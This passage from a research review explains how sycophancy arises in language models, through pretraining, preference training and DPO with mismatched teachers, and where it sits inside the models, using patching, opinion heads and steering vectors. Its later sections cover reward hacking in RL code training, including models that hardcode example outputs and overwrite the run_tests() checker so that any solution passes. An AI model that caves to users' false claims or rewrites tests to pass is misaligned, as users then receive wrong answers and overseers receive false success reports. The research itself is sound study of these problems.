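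Researchers tested 13 models from five families, each with a base model and its descendants, for two behaviors. The first is deferring to claims in the prompt. Every base model did this, and each gave sensible weight to the source, deferring more to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. This behavior therefore comes from pretraining. It may start very early, since *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a suggested answer began to sway OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, within the first few billion tokens. The second behavior is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering a reason or an alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training gave them up more often than its base model did, even when the two were equally confident in the answer.

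This leaves open which later stage is responsible. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through training on three benchmarks. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. Some scores had little room to rise. One model had already reached 91.8 percent on political and other opinions before preference training. The benchmark that tests whether models abandon correct answers also uses rebuttals that escalate to justifications and citations, which could sway a model that would ignore a bare objection. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that preference training creates most sycophancy. The claim that it amplifies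 existing sycophancy is easier to defend.

### How a small bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this amplification happens. It starts from the formula given earlier for the ideal outcome of preference training, which multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r / β). Here k stands for 1/β, the strength of optimization (the paper uses β for this quantity). For a given prompt, dividing by Z, the average of exp(k·r) over the old model's responses, makes the new probabilities sum to one.

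Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. If we treat the whole course of training as a single update, the Price equation reduces to its selection term, and the rate of agreement changes by

Cov(A, exp(k·r)) / Z

Agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when the old model's agreeing responses have a higher average exponential weight than its corrections.

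Suppose a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the old model agrees 30 percent of the time. Agreeing responses earn a reward of 0.5, corrections earn 0, and k is 1. The exponential weights are 1.649 and 1, and Z is 0.3 × 1.649 + 0.7, or 1.195. The new rate of agreement is 0.3 × 1.649 / 1.195, or about 41.4 percent, a rise of 11.4 points. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.649, or 0.136, and dividing it by Z gives the same rise.

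With k = 4, the same reward gap would raise the model's rate of agreement to 76 percent. But if the old model had been confident of the facts and agreed only 2 percent of the time, k = 1 would raise the rate to just 3.3 percent, because optimization would have little agreement to amplify.

When optimization is weak, exp(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r, and the rate of agreement changes by approximately k·p·(1 − p)·Δ. Here p is the old rate of agreement and Δ is the mean reward gap, the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of corrections. With weak optimization, the sign of Δ therefore determines whether agreement rises or falls. In the example, the approximation gives 10.5 points, close to the exact figure.

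Under strong optimization, the average reward can mislead, because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to very high rewards. In a hypothetical case, every correction receives a reward of 1, while 99 percent of agreeing responses receive 0.5 and the remaining 1 percent are dazzling and receive 6. Agreement has the lower average reward, and it declines under weak optimization (k = 0.1). Under strong optimization (k = 1), it increases because the few dazzling responses outweigh all the others.

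The reward gap in turn comes from the raters. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that raters prefer response y to response y′ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), so the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that raters choose the first. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a mild bias, in which raters pick the agreeing response 62 percent of the time. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, Δ equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. If it can't, Δ is still positive if the bias is large enough relative to the model's errors.

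Averaging log-odds can make the reward favor correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that in nine such pairs out of ten, 60 percent of raters prefer agreement, and in the tenth only 1 percent do. The average log-odds for agreement are about −0.09, so the reward leans slightly toward correction. A few flattering answers that raters find outrageous can shift the reward toward correction more than many mildly unpopular ones.

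Raters may favor agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason led Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The high margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the datasets in that audit differ in too many other ways to settle it.

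Training with AI raters can also make a model sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well with a judge that followed the rubric, and trained it again with a rubric that favored the opposite value. For all 20 values, the model trained on the original rubric agreed inappropriately more often. The average difference was only 3 percentage points after 1,000 steps, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Still, only the rubric differed between the paired runs, so this is stronger evidence of a cause than anything OpenAI has reported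 about thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

### Measuring the tilt, and a minimal penalty

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the reward gap is by adding a user's wrong belief, or a challenge to the model's answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On the rest, optimizing for reward should make a model more honest.

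They tested this by dividing the prompts according to the sign of the gap. For each prompt, they sampled several responses from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the gap favored agreement and decreased on the others. The method partly guarantees this result, because reward scores were used both to divide the prompts and to choose the responses. But the researchers had measured the gap on responses from a different model, so it did predict the direction of the change for responses that weren't used to calculate it. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it came from.

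The theory also yields a repair, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = (1/k) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(k·r) over the old model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over its corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary. In the Great Wall example λ is ln(1.649), or 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 30 percent. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the penalized one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

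The penalty only prevents amplification, so the original 30 percent remains. Developers would also need a detector that recognizes agreement with false beliefs, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of many responses, so the approach is promising but not yet fully tested.

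### Sycophancy from data without flattery

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case of sycophancy that biased raters can't easily explain. They gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model abandoned its correct answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent of the time after direct preference optimization (DPO). The final stage, reinforcement learning, hardly changed that rate.

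The DPO dataset contains about 260,000 pairs of responses written by other language models, known as teachers. In nearly half the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the response marked as better and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote the one marked as worse. Nobody compared the two responses in these pairs, and the developers relied on the large model being better on average. The large model also caves in to objections more often, 13.6 percent of the time compared with 0.6 percent for the small one.

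Blank and colleagues suspected that the student was learning this difference between its teachers along with the difference in quality. The reasoning starts from what DPO can infer from the labels. If teacher C wrote every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each teacher would write y. Anything that C does more often than R earns a positive reward, whether or not it makes a response better. If C caves in at a rate s_C and R at a rate s_R, the reward for caving in should be roughly ln(s_C / s_R).

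They trained 15 new students on the same prompts with different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variance in the students' sycophancy. When they swapped the labels on the original pairs, making the small model's responses the chosen ones, sycophancy dropped from 35 percent (38 percent in their full table of results) to 0.6 percent. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the direction of the comparison must have caused the difference.

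Training on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that, like DPO, contrast chosen with rejected responses increased it at least as much as DPO. A second model, Tülu 3, had become slightly less sycophantic during its original DPO stage, but its sycophancy more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained it with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B as teachers.

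The label swap is a striking experiment, but it is a poor way to fix sycophancy. Imitating the small model made the student much less capable. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 56 percent to 39 percent, partly because it sometimes ran out of space before answering. The student with swapped labels also did not become resistant to user pressure in general, and still gave in 82 percent of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer.

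DPO taught OLMo 3 to give in to bare objections, but the model already gave in to named wrong answers 97.5 percent of the time before DPO, and that rate barely changed. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues, who found that preference training raised the same model's rate of abandoning correct answers only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. Their rebuttals could include another answer and an argument for it.

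### Why filtering failed

If a few thousand flattering examples had caused the increase, deleting them should have undone it. Blank and colleagues looked for examples in which a user corrects a fact and the model gives in. They found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact at all, and in those the user was typically asking for something the model had left out. They then ranked the pairs with probe-based data attribution, a method for finding training examples whose effect on the model's activations resembles a given behavior, in this case sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

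Experiments with smaller datasets show why filtering didn't reduce sycophancy. A student trained on 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen teachers gave in to pressure 14 percent of the time. With 50,000 pairs the rate was 27 percent, and with 75,000 it was 31 percent, about the same as the official model's. Since 75,000 random pairs are enough to match the official model, a filter that deletes 60,000 leaves more than enough in the full dataset. A second method was meant to find the pairs that most encourage giving in, but under OLMo 3's own training settings, the 25,000 pairs it ranked highest made a student no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones.

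The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so a model would still learn it from whatever examples remained after filtering.

### Biased raters or mismatched teachers?

If biased preferences had caused OLMo 3's sycophancy, the chosen responses in its training data should have endorsed users' false beliefs more often than the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues checked this by having a language model score every pair for agreement. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed the user's belief, it was the chosen one 10.6 percent of the time if the belief was false and 87.3 percent of the time if it was true. Under Shapira's theory, training on this data should have made the model less sycophantic.

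The covariance theorem still holds, because it applies to any reward, whatever its source. The problem is in how the reward is derived from comparisons. Shapira and colleagues derive the reward on a prompt from choices between responses to the same prompt, but OLMo 3's data contain hardly any prompts in which a user disputes a correct answer. The model's behavior on such prompts depends on what it generalizes from all the other prompts, which the theory doesn't cover. The log-ratio account assumes that students learn the difference between their teachers even in situations absent from the data. The correlation suggests that this is roughly true, but nobody has yet explained why.

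The two accounts can each be right about different models, and possibly both about the same one. GPT-4o's update used real reactions from users, so a bias toward agreement could directly affect its training. OLMo 3 acquired the bias from its teacher models. But Qwen3-32B must have acquired its own sycophancy from something, and if that was human preferences, biased raters are also an origin of OLMo 3's sycophancy, indirectly through Qwen3-32B.

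The two explanations lead to different remedies. On Shapira's account, a developer should measure the reward gap on prompts that contain false beliefs, penalize agreement where the gap is positive, and perhaps have people rate responses to prompts they didn't write. Little of this would have helped with OLMo 3, whose preference data already favored correction. Blank and colleagues instead recommend using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by letting a judge choose among responses from a large pool of models. When they trained on only the part of OLMo 3's data made this way, sycophancy rose only to 21 percent. To compare candidate teachers, a developer can put a few thousand objections to each one before generating any data. This check would not help with sycophancy caused by ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because those came from users and there was no teacher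 to replace.

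## Sycophancy explained by computation inside the model

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced what three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compute when they give in to a user, which an account of training does not describe. They found that a small group of attention heads passes on the user's opinion several layers before the model settles on an answer. Their main example is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

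### One question, three prompts

Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is (D), helium, and one wrong option is (B), hydrogen. The plain prompt contains only the question and its options. The deceptive prompt adds a wrong opinion from the user, "I believe the answer is (B)". The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but swaps the two letters, so helium is (B) and hydrogen is (D).

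The model answers B to both the deceptive and the label-swapped prompt. With the labels swapped, B is correct, and the model reaches it in the ordinary way. A step that matters only for the deceptive prompt therefore probably has to do with the opinion.

The questions came from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering. Chen and colleagues kept only those that the model answered correctly, even with the options swapped, and for which at least one wrong opinion changed its answer. Wrong opinions changed Llama's answer on 32.8 percent of the questions it otherwise got right.

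### Patching one run into another

To locate the opinion's effect, the researchers used patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the plain prompt and saved the last token's activations at one layer. Then they ran the deceptive prompt and put the saved activations in the same place. If the answer moves back from B toward D, the activations they replaced were helping to produce B. They measured this as

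recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

Here Δ is the model's raw score for D minus its raw score for B, and the target is the run that receives the activations. Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the deceptive run and 1 after patching. Recovery is then 3/6, or 0.5. A recovery of 0 means patching changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

When the target was the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, so the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onward. When the target was the deceptive run, recovery began to rise at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token about five layers before retrieval begins, and it biases that retrieval. The order was the same in Mistral-7B, where retrieval starts at layer 18, and in Gemma-2-9B, where it starts at layer 28.

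### The opinion heads

Patching one head at a time revealed two groups. From layer 17 onward, the heads that mattered in the label-swapped run mattered about as much in the deceptive run (correlation 0.85), so they probably retrieve answers whether or not anyone has stated an opinion. Several earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion, and Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. A simple classifier could identify the user's suggested answer from their output, but was much worse at identifying the correct answer.

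Patching Llama's four strongest opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100 percent to 13.5 percent. The share started at 100 percent because the test used only questions that the model had answered sycophantically. The other two models, Mistral and Gemma, relied on more heads. Patching ten heads in each left 18.6 percent of answers sycophantic in Mistral and 23.0 percent in Gemma.

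This kind of patching requires a matching prompt without the opinion, which isn't available when a chatbot is in use. Ablation requires no second prompt, but it removes everything a head does, including work unrelated to opinions. Ablating a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy on deceptive prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6. In Mistral and Gemma, the largest gains from one head were 16.0 and 17.8 points, and the largest losses were 4.9 and 5.3. In Llama, ablating a few heads together removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on plain prompts.

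To test whether the heads pass on the suggested answer itself or only a pointer to it, the researchers copied head outputs from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Outputs from retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer much more likely to appear. Outputs from opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect, so they seem to carry mostly a pointer, roughly "the option the user named", which is of little use in another prompt.

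Most of this mechanism forms before the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were also among the ten strongest in its base model. However, the Instruct model's top ten had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the retrieval heads had hardly changed. The overlap agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that much of a model's sycophancy is in place before preference training. The comparison can't show which later stage strengthened the opinion heads, because it covers all the later stages at once.

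### Stated opinions and bare objections

Chen and colleagues tried three other ways of stating an opinion to check whether these heads only copied a letter from the prompt, which would explain little outside multiple-choice tests. In the first, the model answered trivia questions freely, with no letters to copy. In the second, the user proposed a wrong answer only after the model had given the right one. In the third, the user described the wrong answer without naming it, calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Each time, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the original test.

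The overlap fell to four of ten when the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Some of the heads that mattered in this case had worked slightly against the user's answer when the user gave one. Several of them carried the model's original correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it and the model then picks another. The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for the opinion heads, because it rests partly on what a classifier can detect in the heads' output. Gemma also gave in to bare objections so rarely that there were only 12 examples, too few to be useful here.

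Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of objection in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained classifiers to recognize sycophantic reversals from the activations, then steered against the direction each classifier had learned. Steering a few attention heads in the middle layers reduced reversals of correct answers from 40.7 to 34.4 percent in Gemma and from 51.7 to 25.0 percent in Llama. In Gemma, a classifier on the residual stream (the running total of everything the layers have added to a token's vector) was up to 99.6 percent accurate, but steering there had little effect, leaving reversals at 41.2 percent.

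Genadi and colleagues also found that the heads they steered attend heavily to the user's doubt. But attention alone is poor evidence that a head causes the behavior. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), one head's attention shifted more than any other's when a prompt described a sycophantic persona, yet removing that head barely changed the model's output.

### Late-layer override

Earlier work had placed sycophancy later in the network. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the early layers, no answer was clearly ahead, whether or not the prompt included a user's wrong opinion. The two cases separated between layers 16 and 19, and by about layer 19 the user's answer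 was ahead. Wang and colleagues concluded that the opinion overrides learned knowledge in the late layers.

The two findings are consistent because the logit lens can detect an answer only once it is in a form the output step can use. Chen and colleagues repeated the test and also saw the answers separate only after layer 16. Patching doesn't require that form, so it could detect the opinion at around layer 12, when it was still only a pointer. The wrong answer appears in the late layers, but its cause is present earlier.

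Wang and colleagues tested for causation by patching, which cut Llama's sycophancy by 36 percent. But they patched the last layer, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so the result provides little evidence about where the user's opinion entered the computation.

"Override" may also be the wrong word, because in Wang's own curves the correct answer never gained a strong lead that the opinion could overturn. Work on persuasive text also suggests that the model retrieves the wrong option instead of finding the right one and discarding it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found a few attention heads that copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama-3, the strongest was in layer 17, where retrieval begins in Chen's experiments. Persuasive text redirected these heads from the correct option to the wrong one, and shallower heads that attend to the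 text's keywords contributed to the shift.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) disagree in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* and describe a late layer that erases the correct answer. They found more erasure when a wrong medical hint came from a more authoritative source. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a user's claimed expertise changed sycophancy by at most 4.4 points in any model. Chen's prompts did not vary who held the opinion, so they can't show whether the opinion heads also carry information about its source.

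Another possibility is that the model detects the user's error and agrees anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found heads that signal a false statement both when a model judges it in isolation and when a user asserts it. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent and barely changed factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues object that these heads probably track truth rather than opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. Both may be right about the heads they studied. Silencing Pandey's heads makes a model more sycophantic and silencing Chen's makes it less so, which would be expected if Pandey's heads restrain agreement and Chen's promote it.

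### Does "sycophancy" name one mechanism?

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behavior, they computed a steering direction from the difference in average activations. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The direction for praise was distinct from the other two throughout.

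Steering mostly changed the intended behavior. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward agreement with false claims changed the rate of such agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the most affected other behavior changed by 1.0. Steering praise in Llama-3.1-8B was less selective, changing praise by 38.8 points and the most affected other behavior by 7.9. The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so a general signal for truth may partly explain their separation. This makes praise the clearer case of a separate mechanism.

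Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided agreement differently, into factual and opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model drops a correction of a false claim after the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it drops a neutral position on a matter of opinion and adopts the user's view. They made a steering vector from each kind and tested each vector on both kinds. The table shows the largest change in the rate of sycophancy, in percentage points.

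| Model | Sycophancy measured | Vector from the same kind | Vector from the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma the two vectors were nearly interchangeable, with a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama the similarity was −0.11, and each vector worked much better on its own kind of sycophancy. Applying the vectors separately in Llama also reduced sycophancy more than combining them. Without spoiling the answers, Baez and colleagues lowered opinion sycophancy to 7 percent with separate vectors and 14 percent with one combined vector, and factual sycophancy to 9 and 11 percent, respectively.

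The two kinds of sycophancy may appear unified in Gemma partly because their wording is similar. A classifier given only the text of Gemma's responses recognized factual sycophancy almost as well as one that used activations. If Gemma begins both kinds of sycophantic response with "You're right", a vector made from either kind could work partly by making that phrase more likely.

Whether two behaviors share a mechanism also depends on what counts as the mechanism. Pandey found that agreement on matters of opinion uses many of the same attention heads as agreement with factual errors, but that the heads write their output in nearly unrelated directions. Ablating those heads would affect both behaviors, while a steering vector could affect only one. A single "sycophancy" vector often works, but this is weak evidence of a single mechanism, because a vector averaged over mixed examples can overlap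 with several separate directions. "Sycophancy" is a useful name for a family of behaviors, but a developer has to check which of them a fix has changed.

### What the opinion heads predict, and what a repair might miss

One prediction from Chen's account held up. If the heads carry the user's opinion and don't merely copy words, they should still matter when the user describes an answer without naming it, and they did. But this didn't test whether the account can predict which prompts will make a model give in. Llama resisted every wrong opinion on about two thirds of the questions it could answer, and Chen and colleagues dropped those questions before patching. A direct test would check whether the opinion heads respond more strongly on the questions where the model gives in. How strongly the model favors its own answer presumably matters too.

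The effects of small changes to a prompt are also hard to predict from a list of attention heads. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end, without rewording it, made all five models more sycophantic, by up to 9.9 points.

Finding the heads in a newly trained model is not enough to predict how sycophantic it will be. Meta built Llama-3.3-70B from the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but updated the later training. Pandey reports that sycophancy fell tenfold between the two while the shared heads persisted. A prediction would require measuring how strongly the heads influence the answer, which can only be done once the model exists, and by then testing it with a few hundred questions would take less work. Internal signals have also not helped much in screening data before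 training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes another attempt to filter OLMo 3's preference data, which reduced sycophancy only slightly.

The case for repair is better, since ablating a few heads removed most of Llama's sycophancy on the original multiple-choice prompts. Chen and colleagues used only patching for other ways of stating an opinion, so we don't know whether ablation works on those. Their deceptive prompts also contained only wrong opinions. The opinion heads act early, and in the models Vennemeyer's group examined, early layers hardly distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. Ablating the heads may therefore also make a model ignore users who are right, which would do the most harm on questions it can't answer by itself.

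A repair aimed at opinion heads may also miss bare objections, which name no alternative answer. In Llama, sycophancy under bare objections depends mostly on other heads. Four of the ten strongest heads overlap, so the repair might still have some effect. Blank and colleagues used 11 bare objections for their main measure of OLMo 3's sycophancy, but Chen and colleagues did not study OLMo 3, so applying the Llama result to it is an inference.

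## Reward hacking in models trained to write code

When developers train a model to write code through reinforcement learning, they can usually read the tests that determine its reward. When they train on human preferences, they have to infer what the raters were rewarding. If a model learns to cheat on coding tasks, developers can usually find out what rewarded the cheating, but predicting which training run will go wrong, and when, is much harder.

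### Almost every reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. They distinguish the true reward, which scores what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which training actually uses. J(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

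J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the work worse.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner gets less from it, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's ranking in this way, as long as the robot always makes the same choices.

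This protection disappears if the robot can act partly at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic 60 percent of the time and does nothing else, which earns 0.6 from both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time, which earns 0.5 from the proxy but 1.5 from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when policies may act at random, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

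By this definition, practically every reward for writing code is hackable, because language models choose their words partly at random and no set of tests ranks every possible program exactly as its users would. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that behavior should count as hacking only when the true reward falls below some threshold. The definition also covers only what optimization could do, so developers can't use it to predict whether a particular run will go wrong.

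### A bad measure or an open door

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, distinguishes systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. A system can game the signal when the reward measures the wrong thing. Breaking a constraint requires a loophole in the environment and can happen even if the reward measures the right thing.

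*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) builds an example of each from LeetCode problems, which are short programming exercises. In the "lazy" environment, the model is prompted to write minimal code that passes the examples shown, and any program that passes them gets full reward. Given a problem about coloring a grid, a model wrote a program that returned the example answers: 3 for a one-by-one grid, 6 for a one-by-two grid and 580986 for a five-by-five grid. It returned 0 for every other grid, which made it useless beyond the examples.

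In the "overwrite" environment, the prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code. If the model writes its own function with that name, the checker runs the model's version, which can approve any solution. The original tests measure the right thing, but the model can replace them.

Skalse and colleagues note that this boundary is imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering. One could therefore describe the overwrite loophole as a reward function that didn't deduct points for rewriting the tests. The distinction is still useful for choosing a fix, since the lazy environment needs better tests and the overwrite environment needs tests the model can't replace.

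The reward was misspecified in both environments. But every run in the overwrite environment had the same misspecified reward, so the misspecification cannot explain why hacking took over at different times in different runs.

### What determines when hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs that followed 33 recipes. A recipe consists of a starting model, a set of problems in a given order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem. The starting models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The team defined the onset of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the attempts were hacks.

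In these runs, hacking could take over much later in a model with a higher initial hacking rate than in one that rarely hacked at first. The model that rarely hacked could discover the exploit and amplify it quickly. Changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts or the learning rate also changed when hacking took over, even with the same starting model. Repeated runs with the same settings differed too, because the model's attempts are random.

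The training method helps explain why the initial rate is a poor guide. The team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

a = (q − μ) / σ

Here q is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes an attempt more likely if a is positive and less likely otherwise. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing either the real tests or the weaker check earned 3 more.

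Suppose that one of 16 attempts is a successful hack and the other 15 compile but fail. The hack's advantage, a, is about 3.9. If eight of those 15 had solved the problem honestly, it would be about 0.9. Training therefore reinforces the same hack more than four times as strongly when the model can't otherwise solve the problem.

SimHack is a simulator that tracks these pushes without modeling the language model's weights or activations. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or neither. The team estimated the starting values by sampling the model 1,024 times on each overwrite problem before training. The simulator then repeats three steps:

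1. Take the problems that the recipe schedules next and draw random attempts from their stored probabilities.
2. Compute a for each attempt.
3. Update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the current batch.

The update works on log-odds. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of a hack relative to "neither" on a given problem. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

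Δ_new = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

where η scales with the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the tendency that training has already produced, and b adds to it directly, for instance when a successful hack on one problem makes hacks more likely on another. Both depend on the attempts just drawn, and the simulator learns how from records of real runs.

For example, if 1 percent of attempts at a problem are initially hacks and the rest are neither hacks nor correct, hacks become half of the attempts when Δ reaches about 4.6. With η = 1, b = 0.1 and A = 0, that takes 46 steps. Raising A to 0.05 reduces this to 25 steps, so a small difference in how strongly hacking reinforces itself can greatly change when hacking becomes common.

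### Testing the forecast

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, all with the same recipe, and used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the larger model. They compared these predictions with ten real runs per recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85. Using five of the real runs of each recipe to predict the other five was less accurate, with an error of 23.5 percent and a rank correlation of 0.67. Onset varies so much between runs that five give a poor estimate of the median, whereas the simulator can run a hundred times with almost no compute. The ten small-model runs used to fit it took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

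One of the eight recipes, with a low learning rate, gave an error of exactly zero for both methods. Its runs probably never reached onset, and the team recorded the last training step for such runs. Without that recipe, the simulator still has the lower error, about 12.9 percent against 26.9 percent for five real runs. But it was barely better at predicting the early end of the range, which matters most to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over. Its loss for the 20th percentile was 0.079, against 0.083 for five real runs.

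The team also used the simulator to choose the order of the problems. They compared many orders in simulation, picked four that they had designed by hand, and trained real models on them. On average, these models trained 96.6 percent longer before hacking took over than models given four ordinary orders, and their honest accuracy before that point was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. One of the ordinary orders put the problems most prone to hacking first, so the gain over the best ordinary order was probably smaller.

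Training on easy problems first, a popular choice, led to hacking earlier than many of the alternative orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come at the end, when few honest attempts succeed alongside the hacks. The GRPO arithmetic supports this explanation.

These are predictions about runs the simulator had not seen, and no one could have derived them from the explanation that "the reward was misspecified." Making them required earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that recognized the hack, so SimHack can forecast when a known exploit will take over but can't predict exploits that nobody has found.

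### A direction for shortcuts

SimHack treats the model as a source of attempts and leaves out what happens inside it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) examined activations during a similar kind of hacking. They trained Phi-4-mini (a 4-billion-parameter Microsoft model) and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the test function.

At first the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own solutions failed. After about ten steps they began trying to solve the problems honestly. At around step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with statements that only print a message. This happened with all five random seeds for each model. On easier problems, Phi kept solving honestly. When the researchers limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. As in SimHack,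 hacking was most successful when honest attempts earned little reward.

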